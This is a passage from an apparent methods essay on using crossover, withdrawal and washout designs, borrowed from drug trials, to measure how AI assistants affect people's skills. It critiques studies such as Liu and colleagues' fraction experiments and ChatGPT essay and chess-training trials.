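Suspected carryover led many statisticians to advise against crossovers altogether. Willan and Pater examined that advice in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) and argued that it was often too cautious. Carryover biases a crossover, but comparing people with themselves removes so much random variation that the crossover may still be better at detecting an effect. They calculated that this is so when

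carryover ÷ treatment effect < 2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two periods. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 1, so carryover would have to be as large as the treatment effect before the ordinary trial became more powerful. At that point, carryover cuts the crossover estimate in half, but its standard error is also half that of a comparison using period 1 alone, so the two designs are equally likely to detect an effect. If ρ is 0.7, the limit rises to about 1.2. Willan and Pater thought that so much carryover was unlikely in many drug trials. A drug's leftover effect is seldom larger than the effect it had while the patient was taking it.

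The argument is a good one for drugs, but it concerns only whether a trial can detect an effect. Carryover still biases the estimate of the effect's size. The argument also assumes that a treatment with no effect leaves no carryover. That assumption is much less safe for an AI assistant, which can change what people learn without changing how they perform while using it.

Suppose an assistant adds nothing to anyone's score, but people who use it learn less. Everyone scores 60 in period 1. In period 2, the people who used the assistant first score 58 without it, while the people who practised unaided first score 65 with it, as they would have without it. Scores with the assistant are higher than unaided scores by 2 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The crossover estimate of the assistant's effect is the average of these differences, 3.5 points, although the true effect is zero.

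### When carryover is the result

Drug researchers use crossovers mostly for conditions such as migraine and asthma, which a treatment can relieve without curing. They avoid the design when the treatment can change a patient permanently, as surgery or a vaccine can. In Penn State's educational example of this problem, what people learn in the first period affects them permanently.

Lasting carryover in medicine can be behavioral as well as biological. Shi and Ye describe an HIV prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill in random order. The ring needs no attention for a month once in place, so women who had got used to it might find it harder to remember a daily pill. Waiting for a drug to leave the body does not undo a habit. An AI user may similarly get out of the habit of checking their own work.

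Carryover effects make it harder to measure a drug's current effect, but in studies of skill they are often the main result. They include any skill gain or loss that persists after people lose the assistant. Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that a long enough washout is the only defence against carryover. In a skill trial, however, a gap long enough to remove all carryover would also remove the lasting effect that the researchers wanted to find.

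A trial of balance training for Parkinson's disease shows the difference between the two points of view. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023) reanalysed its data on 16 patients in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*. The patients had three months of balance exercises and a period of usual care, in random order. Their balance was scored, with higher scores meaning better balance.

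| Order | Start | End of period 1 | End of period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, then usual care | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Usual care, then exercise | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.3 |

An ordinary crossover analysis makes the exercise look less effective because the patients who exercised first kept most of their improvement after they stopped. Their scores fell by only 0.9 points, while the other group gained 2.1 from its exercise period, so the crossover estimate is 1.5 points. At the end of period 1, the group that exercised first scored 4.8 points higher than the other group, although it had started 0.8 points higher.

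Sparrow and colleagues recommend adding a carryover term to the model. In their simulations, this removed the bias when the treatment effect stayed the same across periods, though it often made the estimate less precise. The balance scores suggest that the effect may have changed, since the group that exercised first gained 3.6 points while exercising and the other group gained 2.1. In such a small trial, though, that difference could be chance. In the spreadsheet trial, the same correction would give an effect of 20 points and carryover of −2, and would still not detect the 7-point difference.

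### Where a crossover still works

A crossover is a sound way to measure the availability effect in people whose skill is stable. Suppose experienced radiologists read one set of scans with AI and an equally difficult set without it, on consecutive days and in random order. One day with an assistant is unlikely to change a skill built over 20 years. Shi and Ye show that if neither condition leaves any carryover, the crossover correctly estimates the average of the AI's effects in the two periods, even if AI helps more in one than in the other. METR's trial with experienced programmers also compared the same people working with and without AI.

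Researchers should use new cases in each period, because participants may remember answers they saw while using AI. They should also keep the periods short, because even specialists' skills may change over months. The drop in adenoma detection after AI arrived in colonoscopy suggests this but doesn't prove it. Beginners are a poor choice for these trials because they can learn a lot in a single session.

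Since the carryover test cannot show that skill was stable, researchers have to justify a crossover with what they know about the task and the participants. Medical researchers often omit this justification. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and related eye conditions. Only four gave a reason for choosing the design, and only 12 discussed carryover.

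### Essays with and without ChatGPT

The best-known AI study to switch people's conditions is hard to interpret. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. Everyone kept the same condition for the first three of four sessions, which took place over four months. In the fourth session, people from the language model group wrote without tools, and people from the no-tools group wrote with the language model. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps, scored the essays and asked people to quote from what they had just written.

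During the first three sessions, the language model group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. The group also had more trouble quoting their own essays. In the fourth session, the people who had stopped using the language model had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign that these people were less engaged, and warned of a "cognitive debt" from relying on AI.

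Only 18 of the 36 people in the two groups that switched completed the fourth session. If the people who returned differed from those who did not, the groups may no longer have been comparable. Everyone in that session also changed conditions, so the two groups differed both in what they had done before and in whether they now had AI. The scores of 58 and 80 in the spreadsheet trial differ in the same two ways. A group that wrote without tools in all four sessions would have shown how former AI users compared with people who had practised unaided.

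Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise further problems. Participants wrote about familiar topics in the fourth session, so practice may have affected the results. They calculate that a study of this kind needed about 159 participants. They also found that the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which of the two switched groups quoted more accurately. The original researchers counted a connection in the brain recordings as "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. On the website of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary. The study gives some reason to investigate lasting harm, but very little evidence that AI use made people worse at writing essays unaided.

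### A game with all four groups

*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) used a much better design for separating current help from learning. In the experiment, 189 people recruited online played a game in which they moved around a circle and caught passing objects worth different numbers of points. An AI assistant continually suggested where to click next. Each person played two eight-minute blocks, and the experiment included all four combinations of AI on and off, with 45 to 48 people in each. Some people therefore played both blocks without AI, a group that a crossover lacks.

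People who always had the assistant performed about 10% better than people who never had it, and people who lost it after the first block did worse in the second. Once unaided, that last group did not score significantly better than people who had been unaided all along. They appeared to do somewhat better than complete beginners had done in their first block, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Karny and colleagues concluded that the assistant had improved performance without teaching people or damaging their skill.

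Karny and colleagues did not test for equivalence, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Players also used the AI for only eight minutes, and the unaided block followed immediately. Some players found the assistant confusing, and some thought it overlooked good strategies, such as heading for a cluster of objects, so there may have been little to learn from its advice.

The game also relied on quick perception and movement, which players still had to supply themselves. Karny and colleagues suspected that people would rely more on AI in tasks that require more strategy. Later work on logic puzzles by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a team that included one of the same researchers, offers some support. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, they let people request AI help whenever they wanted. Heavy users developed less skill than comparable peers,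 while light users did about as well as similar people who used no AI. But people chose how much help to request, so heavy use may partly have been a sign that someone was already struggling.

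## Withdrawal trials: removing the assistant after a period of use

In a withdrawal trial, everyone starts with the treatment and a randomly chosen group loses it, whereas in a crossover trial everyone changes condition. The withdrawal design suits AI assistants in one way, because so many people already use them that researchers need not wait for a new group to form the habit. But stopping a treatment can have effects of its own. Psychiatrists disagree about whether patients who get worse after coming off antidepressants have relapsed or are reacting to the loss of the drug. The same doubt applies to people who do badly after losing an AI assistant.

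### How the design works for drugs

Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, sets out the steps. First, all the patients take the drug, usually knowing what it is. Researchers then choose those who seem to have benefited and randomly assign them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. For a fixed period, the researchers record how severe the symptoms are or whether the condition comes back. Patients whose condition worsens past an agreed limit can leave the trial, so nobody spends long on a treatment that isn't working.

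Amery and Dony proposed the design in 1975 for trials of drugs for angina, a chest pain that comes from the heart. Leaving such patients on a placebo for many months was hard to justify. A withdrawal trial needs only a few weeks of placebo to test a drug that people have taken for a year. One small trial showed that nifedipine was still working, and still needed, in 28 patients already taking it for a type of angina in which the heart's arteries go into spasm. Five of the 15 who switched to a placebo left early because severe angina returned, while none of the 13 who stayed on nifedipine did.

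Results from randomised withdrawal trials apply to people who seemed to do well on the drug, and they can differ a great deal from results in other patients. In the randomised withdrawal trials covered by *Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia*, 54.9% of patients relapsed after stopping the drug, compared with 33.1% of those who continued. In what the review calls cessation studies, the figures were 10.7% and 6.4%. Stopping multiplied the risk of relapse by about 1.7 in both kinds of trial, but it added 22 percentage points in the withdrawal trials and 4 in the cessation studies. People who still use an AI assistant after a year are also a selected group, because those who found it useless have stopped using it. Removing the assistant will probably reduce their performance more than it would reduce an average worker's.

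### When stopping looks like relapse

Lewis, Marston and colleagues recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices for ANTLER, a British trial published in 2021 as *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*. All the patients had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, about 70% of them for three years or more, and all felt well enough to consider stopping. The researchers randomly assigned 238 to continue and 240 to come off the drug. Most of those coming off it took half their usual dose for a month, then half a dose every other day for a month, and then only a placebo. The capsules looked identical throughout.

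Over the year, 56% of the patients who came off the drug had a relapse of depression, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it. The drug may have been preventing relapses, but some of the difference could also come from withdrawal symptoms that counted towards a relapse. At 12 weeks, the patients coming off the drug reported an average of 3.1 new or worse withdrawal symptoms from a list of 15, compared with 1.3 among those who stayed on it. The list included insomnia, tiredness and trouble concentrating. For the researchers to record a relapse, a patient had to have a spell of low mood or lost enjoyment together with at least one further symptom, which could be any of those three.

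Horowitz, Moncrieff and Parkin argued that many of the relapses were probably withdrawal reactions, in a letter responding to The BMJ's news story about the trial, *Half of people who stopped long term antidepressants relapsed within a year* (2021). They pointed out that 90% of the eventual difference in relapse rates had appeared within 12 weeks of the last dose, when withdrawal symptoms are usually at their worst. Patients coming off fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly and causes fewer withdrawal symptoms, relapsed about 25% less than patients coming off two of the other drugs. Of the patients who came off their drug, 71% guessed correctly that they were on the placebo, so some may have got worse because they expected to.

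This evidence is not conclusive, because early relapses would also be expected if the drug had been holding back depression in the most vulnerable patients. The letter relies on a near-perfect correlation between the group difference in withdrawal symptoms and the group difference in depression, but this comes from only four time points, and both differences shrank during the year.

By week 52, the two groups had almost the same average depression scores. Lewis and colleagues think this may be because 39% of the patients who came off their drug had gone back to an antidepressant by then. Horowitz and the other critics reply that about twice as many people in the other group were taking one, so its scores should still have been better if the drug was helping. They suggest reanalysing the data without counting a relapse in anyone who had significant withdrawal symptoms. That would remove false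 relapses but also some real ones, since a patient can have withdrawal symptoms and relapse as well.

Hengartner (2021) makes the same objection to relapse prevention trials generally, not just ANTLER. Estimates of how many patients have withdrawal symptoms depend on how researchers look for them. *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* gives a range of 8% to 28% from analyses of randomised trials, and up to 44% when researchers assessed the symptoms systematically. In a separate paper, Horowitz describes signs that suggest withdrawal: the symptoms start soon after the dose falls, include both physical and psychological complaints, peak and then fade, and improve quickly when the patient takes the drug again.

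### What a drop means when the treatment is AI

Suppose an accounting firm's staff have used an AI assistant for a year. The firm takes it away from a random half of them, and that half starts to make more mistakes. Several things could be responsible:

| Explanation | What has happened | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | People can no longer do what they could do before | A fall below their own earlier unaided scores, which people without AI do not show |
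| Missed practice | People never learned what the work would have taught them | Scores near their old level, but below those of people who practised unaided |
| Disruption | People had built their routine around the assistant | Slow, clumsy work at first, which improves as they settle into a new routine |
| Lower effort | Working alone feels tedious or pointless | More skipped questions and hurried answers, and better scores when good work earns a reward |

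Scores may also drop after withdrawal because the assistant was doing part of the work. A withdrawal trial measures this help, called the availability effect. Drug researchers want to measure it because it shows whether the treatment still works. But hardly anyone doubts that an AI assistant helps, and a person like Ben can score 40 points lower without it and still have lost no skill.

Horowitz's signs of drug withdrawal only partly help to distinguish temporary disruption from lost skill. A drop in performance that fades within days suggests disruption, but people also relearn a skill by using it. Restoring the assistant doesn't help, because it will raise scores in both cases. Researchers also can't hide the removal from participants. ANTLER could at least give its patients identical capsules, but nobody can make a convincing placebo for an assistant that answers questions.

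A modified withdrawal trial would measure skill better. The firm could take the assistant away from a random half of its staff for three months, then test everybody without it on the same day, so that its direct help would not affect the comparison. If the staff who had spent three months without it did better, continued use was probably holding back the others' skills. Staff who had just lost the assistant might be flustered, so they would need some unaided warm-up tasks before the test.

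### Three experiments by Liu and colleagues

Most AI studies that remove the tool randomly assign people to practise with or without AI from the start, then test everyone unaided, so they are not withdrawal trials in the medical sense. They measure the lasting effect of practising with AI compared with practising without it, but only over the time between practice and the test. Because only the AI group loses a tool just before the test, the loss may disrupt or discourage its members and lower their scores, which would then look like a failure to learn.

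Liu and colleagues used a withdrawal design in all three experiments of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with participants recruited online. In the first experiment, 191 people worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and 163 did them alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

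These are the results on the unaided test, with wrong answers calculated as whatever was neither solved nor skipped:

| Experiment | Practice | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | With AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Unaided | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| 2: fractions | With AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Unaided | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | With AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Unaided | 89% | 1% | 10% |

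The first experiment shows a gap of 16 percentage points, or 0.42 standard deviations, but a flawed exclusion rule makes it unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. The second rule was meant to keep only participants who could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group who could not do them could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people who practised unaided, but only 6 of the 191 who practised with AI. They probably removed most of the weakest people from the unaided group and very few from the AI group.

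A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 47 excluded people would have solved none of the test problems. Putting them back gives

With AI: (185 × 0.57) ÷ 191 = 0.55

Unaided: (122 × 0.73) ÷ 163 = 0.55

and the gap disappears. If they would have solved one problem in five, the solve rates would be 56% and 60%. Some of them may have been good at fractions and failed only the attention check, so the real gap could be larger than this. But the first experiment alone does not establish that practising with AI did any harm. Random assignment makes groups comparable, and an exclusion rule that depends on what happens after the treatment begins can undo it.

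Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in the second experiment. Everyone took the short pretest before learning which group they were in. The researchers excluded people who got all of it wrong or failed the attention check, which this time removed 41 people from each group. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked solutions that both groups had already seen, and removed it before the test, so a change in screen layout could no longer explain why the AI group did worse. However, losing old solutions is much less disruptive than losing an assistant that answers everything.

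The gap fell to 6 points, or 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group, the solve rates were 78% after AI practice and 85% after unaided practice. So unequal exclusions do not seem to explain the whole effect, though they may have inflated it in the first experiment. Fan's figure of 0.42 for the whole set matches the results of the first and third experiments but is more than twice that of the second, the largest experiment.

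Two details of the second experiment could still exaggerate the harm. The instructions strongly encouraged the unaided group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and to take their time. Also, everyone had already seen the first of the three test problems during practice. People who had worked it out by hand were more likely to remember it than people who had copied the answer, so a better score on that problem could reflect memory rather than skill with fractions.

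In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, with five questions for practice and three for the test. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or got any pretest question wrong, which left 85 people in the AI group and 83 in the unaided group. The gap on the test was 13 points, or 0.42 standard deviations. It was still 11 points after Liu and colleagues removed the AI group's two lowest scorers to make the groups the same size.

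### How much of the gap is effort?

The third experiment is unlikely to have changed anyone's reading ability. Adults do not forget how to read in ten minutes, and five practice questions cannot teach them much, though they might learn how such questions work. Lower effort more plausibly explains most of the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before.

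The skipped problems point the same way. A skip counts as a failure to solve the problem, so a loss of effort lowers the score that is supposed to measure skill, much as insomnia from drug withdrawal can count towards a relapse of depression. In the first experiment, 9 of the 16 points came from extra skipping and 7 from extra wrong answers. In the second, the split was 3 and 3, and in the third it was about 7 and 6. (The third split is approximate because the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.)

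Skipped problems and wrong answers can both reflect a lack of skill or a lack of effort, since people skip problems they cannot do and make careless mistakes when they are fed up. Paying for correct answers would help to separate the two causes. If paying a dollar for each correct answer closed the gap, the AI users already had the skill but had not made the effort to use it. An employer might still worry about staff who give up more easily, but the remedy would be different from retraining.

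### Why the way people used the AI proves little

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 61% said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. On the unaided test, those who got answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used the assistant solved 89%. These differences do not by themselves show that asking for answers harms unaided performance or that asking for hints is safe.

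But participants chose how to use the assistant and were not randomly assigned. The 37 people who ignored it practised unaided, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems while the control group solved 77%. Their practice cannot easily explain this difference, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task before they saw the assistant. The groups had similar pretest scores, but these are a poor measure of determination. Liu and colleagues caution that these results are not necessarily causal.

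The same caution applies to studies of what people type. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a player of the board game Othello who first sent the assistant "[W]here?!" and then "now?" four times in a row. The player could follow the assistant's answers without learning anything about the board. But someone who types messages like these may also have had little wish to learn Othello.

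When people choose whether to ask for help, researchers can still make a fair comparison by randomly varying how easy it is to ask. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI help was available at a price that researchers varied at random. Comparing people who faced different prices is a fair test because they did not choose the price. In the final phase, without AI, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but this comparison is not a fair test because people chose whether to ask.

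### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned the kind of help high-school students had during practice: a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints, a GPT-4 chatbot that would supply answers, or no AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. During practice, students scored 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group showed no detectable deficit.

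The researchers think students learned less because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The result for the tutor supports this explanation over disruption from losing the assistant. Both AI groups lost their assistant before the exam, and the tutor had raised practice scores by more, so its users lost more help. If losing an assistant were enough to cause a 17% drop, the tutor's users should have shown one too. Students may still have found it more discouraging to lose a chatbot that gave answers than a tutor that made them do the work.

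Fan cautions that the exam result does not prove the tutor harmless. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, notes that the tutor also produced no significant gain on the exam, despite the very large gain in practice. A school that judged the tutor by its practice scores would have expected students to do much better on the exam.

### Chess help on demand

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD worked with two of the same researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, on a longer trial with more than 200 chess students. In *Research platform overview*, Poulidis explains that students played training games against a chess program matched to their level, and the app alerted them to critical positions. Some students, chosen at random, could also press a button at any time to see the best move. Both groups therefore had AI help and differed only in whether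 they could ask for more.

According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students who could press a button for AI help had improved by 30% after 12 weeks, while students without the button had improved by 64%. Those with the button played better during training but did substantially worse when the researchers tested them without AI. They asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last, even though they knew this was a bad idea. One student said in an interview, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

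Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the result. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, 24% fewer games would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, not to 30%. Poulidis and the Bastanis think the rest comes from students skipping the useful struggle with positions that were hard but within their reach. They found that requests for help with such positions harmed learning the most, while requests about very easy or very hard ones had little effect. But students chose when to press the button, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than the comparison between the two groups.

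Students learned less with unlimited help than with rationed help, but the trial had no group that practised without any AI, so it doesn't show whether either was better than ordinary practice. The 30% improvement means that students with the button did not, on average, lose skill. They missed practice and so gained less than they could have. Disruption also seems an unlikely explanation, because Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks after training ended.

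## Washout: waiting before the test

The chess researchers retested their students weeks after training ended, so any annoyance at losing the help button had time to pass. Drug researchers wait for a similar reason, and for many drugs they can calculate how long this washout should last. Nobody can calculate it for an AI assistant, because some of its effects may fade within hours and others over months, and waiting does not make up for practice that a person missed.

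### Setting the gap from a drug's half-life

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. After n half-lives, the fraction left is (1/2)ⁿ, so four half-lives leave 6.25%. *Feasibility of a randomized single-blind crossover trial*, a study of two Parkinson's drugs, used a washout of four half-lives. That meant 48 hours for pramipexole, which has a half-life of up to 12 hours in older patients, and 24 hours for ropinirole, which has a half-life of 6 hours.

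A gap without treatment makes a trial longer and can harm patients, which discourages them from taking part. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) describes an alternative, the analytic washout, for trials in which one person switches repeatedly between treatments. The next treatment starts at once, so the patient is never untreated, but the researchers ignore or give less weight to the first measurements, taken while the old treatment wears off and the new one takes effect. If each treatment lasts a week, for example, they might discard the first day. However, researchers have to assume how long the old treatment's effects carry over and cannot test the assumption, according to *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (Schmid and Yang, 2022).

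An analytic washout for an AI assistant would discard the first tasks people do after losing it. If an accounting firm's staff worked unaided for a week, researchers might ignore Monday's results because people were still adjusting to working without the assistant. But suppose the staff did better on Tuesday because Monday's work had reminded them of things they had forgotten. Discarding Monday's results would then hide a real loss of skill, and a firm that worries about outages needs to know how its staff perform right after losing the assistant. Researchers should publish the early results separately.

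### Two readings of a two-week washout

A half-life describes how long a drug stays in the body, but the drug's effect can last much longer. Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, has a half-life of about three hours, so four half-lives take only half a day. The ELLDOPA trial, published in 2004, used a two-week washout, or about 112 half-lives, and even that may have been too short.

Researchers wanted to know whether levodopa speeds up or slows down Parkinson's disease. They randomly assigned 361 patients with early Parkinson's to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 40 weeks, then stopped treatment and measured impairment two weeks later. The wait was meant to let the drug's relief of symptoms wear off, so that any remaining difference between the groups would reflect the disease itself, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *New Study Suggests Levodopa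 May Slow Progression Of Parkinson's Disease*.

| Daily levodopa | Average change in impairment, start to week 42 |
|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 7.8 points worse |
| 150 mg | 1.9 points worse |
| 300 mg | 1.9 points worse |
| 600 mg | 1.4 points better |

Levodopa may have slowed the disease, or it may still have been giving patients some relief after they stopped taking it. The Hospitalist's *LEAP supports today's practice standards* reports that two neurologists, Susan Bressman and Rachel Saunders-Pullman, described both possibilities. The result at the highest dose slightly favours leftover relief, because those patients ended 1.4 points better than they started, and a drug that only slows a disease cannot make patients better than they were at the start. However, an improvement that small could easily be chance. Brain scans of some patients made the result harder to interpret, because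 a marker of dopamine nerve endings had declined more in the levodopa groups. The drug had either damaged the nerve endings or changed the marker.

Later evidence favours leftover relief as the explanation. *Randomized Delayed-Start Trial of Levodopa in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) found no benefit at week 80 from starting levodopa 40 weeks earlier, which implies that the drug did not change the course of the disease. Part of levodopa's benefit also builds up over repeated doses and lasts for days or weeks after the last one, which is called the long-duration response. *Long-Duration Response to Levodopa in the PPMI-Cohort* (Schnalke, Feige and colleagues, 2026) compared 148 patients with a prediction of how they would have fared untreated. In the 98 patients who showed a long-duration response, it made up about half of the drug's total benefit.

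Some of that lasting benefit may be a skill. *Long-Duration Response to Levodopa in Patients with Early Parkinson's Disease* (Sciacca, 2026) describes a reanalysis of ELLDOPA's finger-tapping tests, which patients took before their next dose. Over the trial, the hand that patients used more improved more than the other. Sciacca takes this as evidence that levodopa helped patients learn movements through use. If so, part of the benefit that remained after the washout came from practice, and we can't use the drug's half-life to predict how long that part lasts.

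### What fades when the assistant goes

Some difficulties people have just after losing an AI assistant should pass quickly. Tiredness from a long session usually goes away overnight. People used to instant answers may find their first unaided problems frustratingly slow, and people used to typing a question may need a while to remember where to look things up. The unaided tests in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* came straight after practice, so all of these difficulties could have lowered the scores.

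Knowledge fades more slowly, through forgetting. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students on a new topic before, just after and a week after they studied it. Those who studied without AI answered 30.6% of the questions correctly before, 56.3% just after and 49.5% a week later. They had lost about a quarter of their gain, although the last test used new questions, which may have been harder or easier.

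A washout cannot return a learner to the starting point, however long it lasts, because waiting does not make up for missed practice. A junior accountant who has always let an assistant reconcile the accounts will be no better at it after six months of waiting, and still has to make up the practice to learn. Doing the work unaided during those months would train the accountant, while doing no accounting at all would lead to forgetting.

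What people do during the gap affects the result. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with an adaptive AI system before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of practice over seven weeks: recalling the material on a fixed schedule, recalling it on an adaptive schedule, or studying with AI as they pleased. How well the learning lasted depended on how this practice was structured. Researchers who wait seven weeks before a test should at least record what people practised in the meantime and whether they used other AI tools.

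A longer gap can make the measurement cleaner, but it also changes what the test measures. A test within minutes of removing the assistant shows how people would cope with a sudden outage, including the effects of irritation and confusion. A test the next morning shows what they can do once they have rested. A test after two months shows what they have retained for an exam or a new job. Researchers should choose the delay that matches the decision they want to inform.

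### Why one test date is not enough

Suppose researchers compare people who practised with AI to people who practised unaided, and test both groups without AI, immediately and two weeks later. These are three possible results, with negative numbers meaning that the AI group did worse:

| What happened | Difference immediately | Difference after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the assistant briefly upset the AI group | −7 | 0 |
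| The AI group learned less | −7 | −7 |
| The AI group learned as much but forgot faster | 0 | −7 |

Researchers need an immediate test to tell weaker learning from faster forgetting, and a delayed test to tell weaker learning from a brief disruption. Even two tests can mislead, because a difference between groups also disappears if both forget everything. Including a group that never practised guards against this mistake, because if the other groups score no better than it does, there is no learning left to compare.

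Testing people twice gives them practice that can affect the second result. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to different delays before a single test. McGhee and colleagues describe a similar trial of the Parkinson's drug lazabemide, in which some patients switched to a placebo after 52 weeks for four weeks, and others after 54 weeks for two. McGhee and colleagues were not sure what this complication achieved, but it lets researchers check whether an effect is still fading between the second and fourth weeks, which ELLDOPA's single two-week washout did not allow.

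*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two test dates. First-year students wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and the researchers analysed data from 55 of the 59 participants. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

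The gap between the groups stayed about the same after two days' rest, which suggests that tiredness or frustration did not cause the ChatGPT group's low score. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot, so the ChatGPT group had probably taken in less to begin with. However, some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which people are bound to remember less well if they did not write them. The students also answered the same questions both times and wrote no programs unaided, so the experiment does not show whether they had become worse programmers.

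An advantage can also last. *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* reports that students who had received AI feedback on a sport skill were still ahead 14 days later, and that both groups had declined at about the same rate. The size of the advantage can depend heavily on when students are tested. Among the medical students in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, the advantage of learning with AI was 0.68 standard deviations immediately, 1.39 after a week and 1.01 after a month.

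Immediate and delayed results can also differ. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over a month. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of wrong answers, and then judged four new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average. Their accuracy on the new items, straight after using it, was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start of the study. But their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session did not change significantly.

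The results from Rani and colleagues give little support for their suggestion that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. Lost skill should also have shown at the beginning of the later sessions, when people had not used the study's chatbot since the previous session, but results at that point were steady. A drop that appears only after people use the chatbot looks more like boredom, tiredness or a habit of waiting to be told the answer. The chatbot may not have caused the drop, since no comparison group judged the news for a month without one. The items also differed between sessions, so the later ones could have been harder. The steady results at the beginning of sessions don't prove that people's skill stayed the same, because a study of 67 people could miss a modest change.

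### Better after a week, worse after 45 days

Two randomised trials with delayed tests reached opposite conclusions about AI and studying. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They allowed only some of the students to use AI. Everyone took a short test without AI straight away, then returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI. Only seven students failed to return, perhaps because the researchers paid $50 for attending both sessions and $5 for only the first.

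The students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on the immediate test and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their essays were hardly better than the others' while they had AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they scored about 0.4 points higher out of 10 for both style and relevance. They also scored higher on the other three of the five aspects graded, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance for those differences or for the difference in overall quality.

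Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain about a third of their advantage. The delayed test also helped with this problem, because cheating on the first test could not directly raise scores on different questions a week later.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, found the reverse. At a university in Brazil, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, half of them with ChatGPT and half without AI. After 45 days they took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5%, and the group without AI scored 68.5%.

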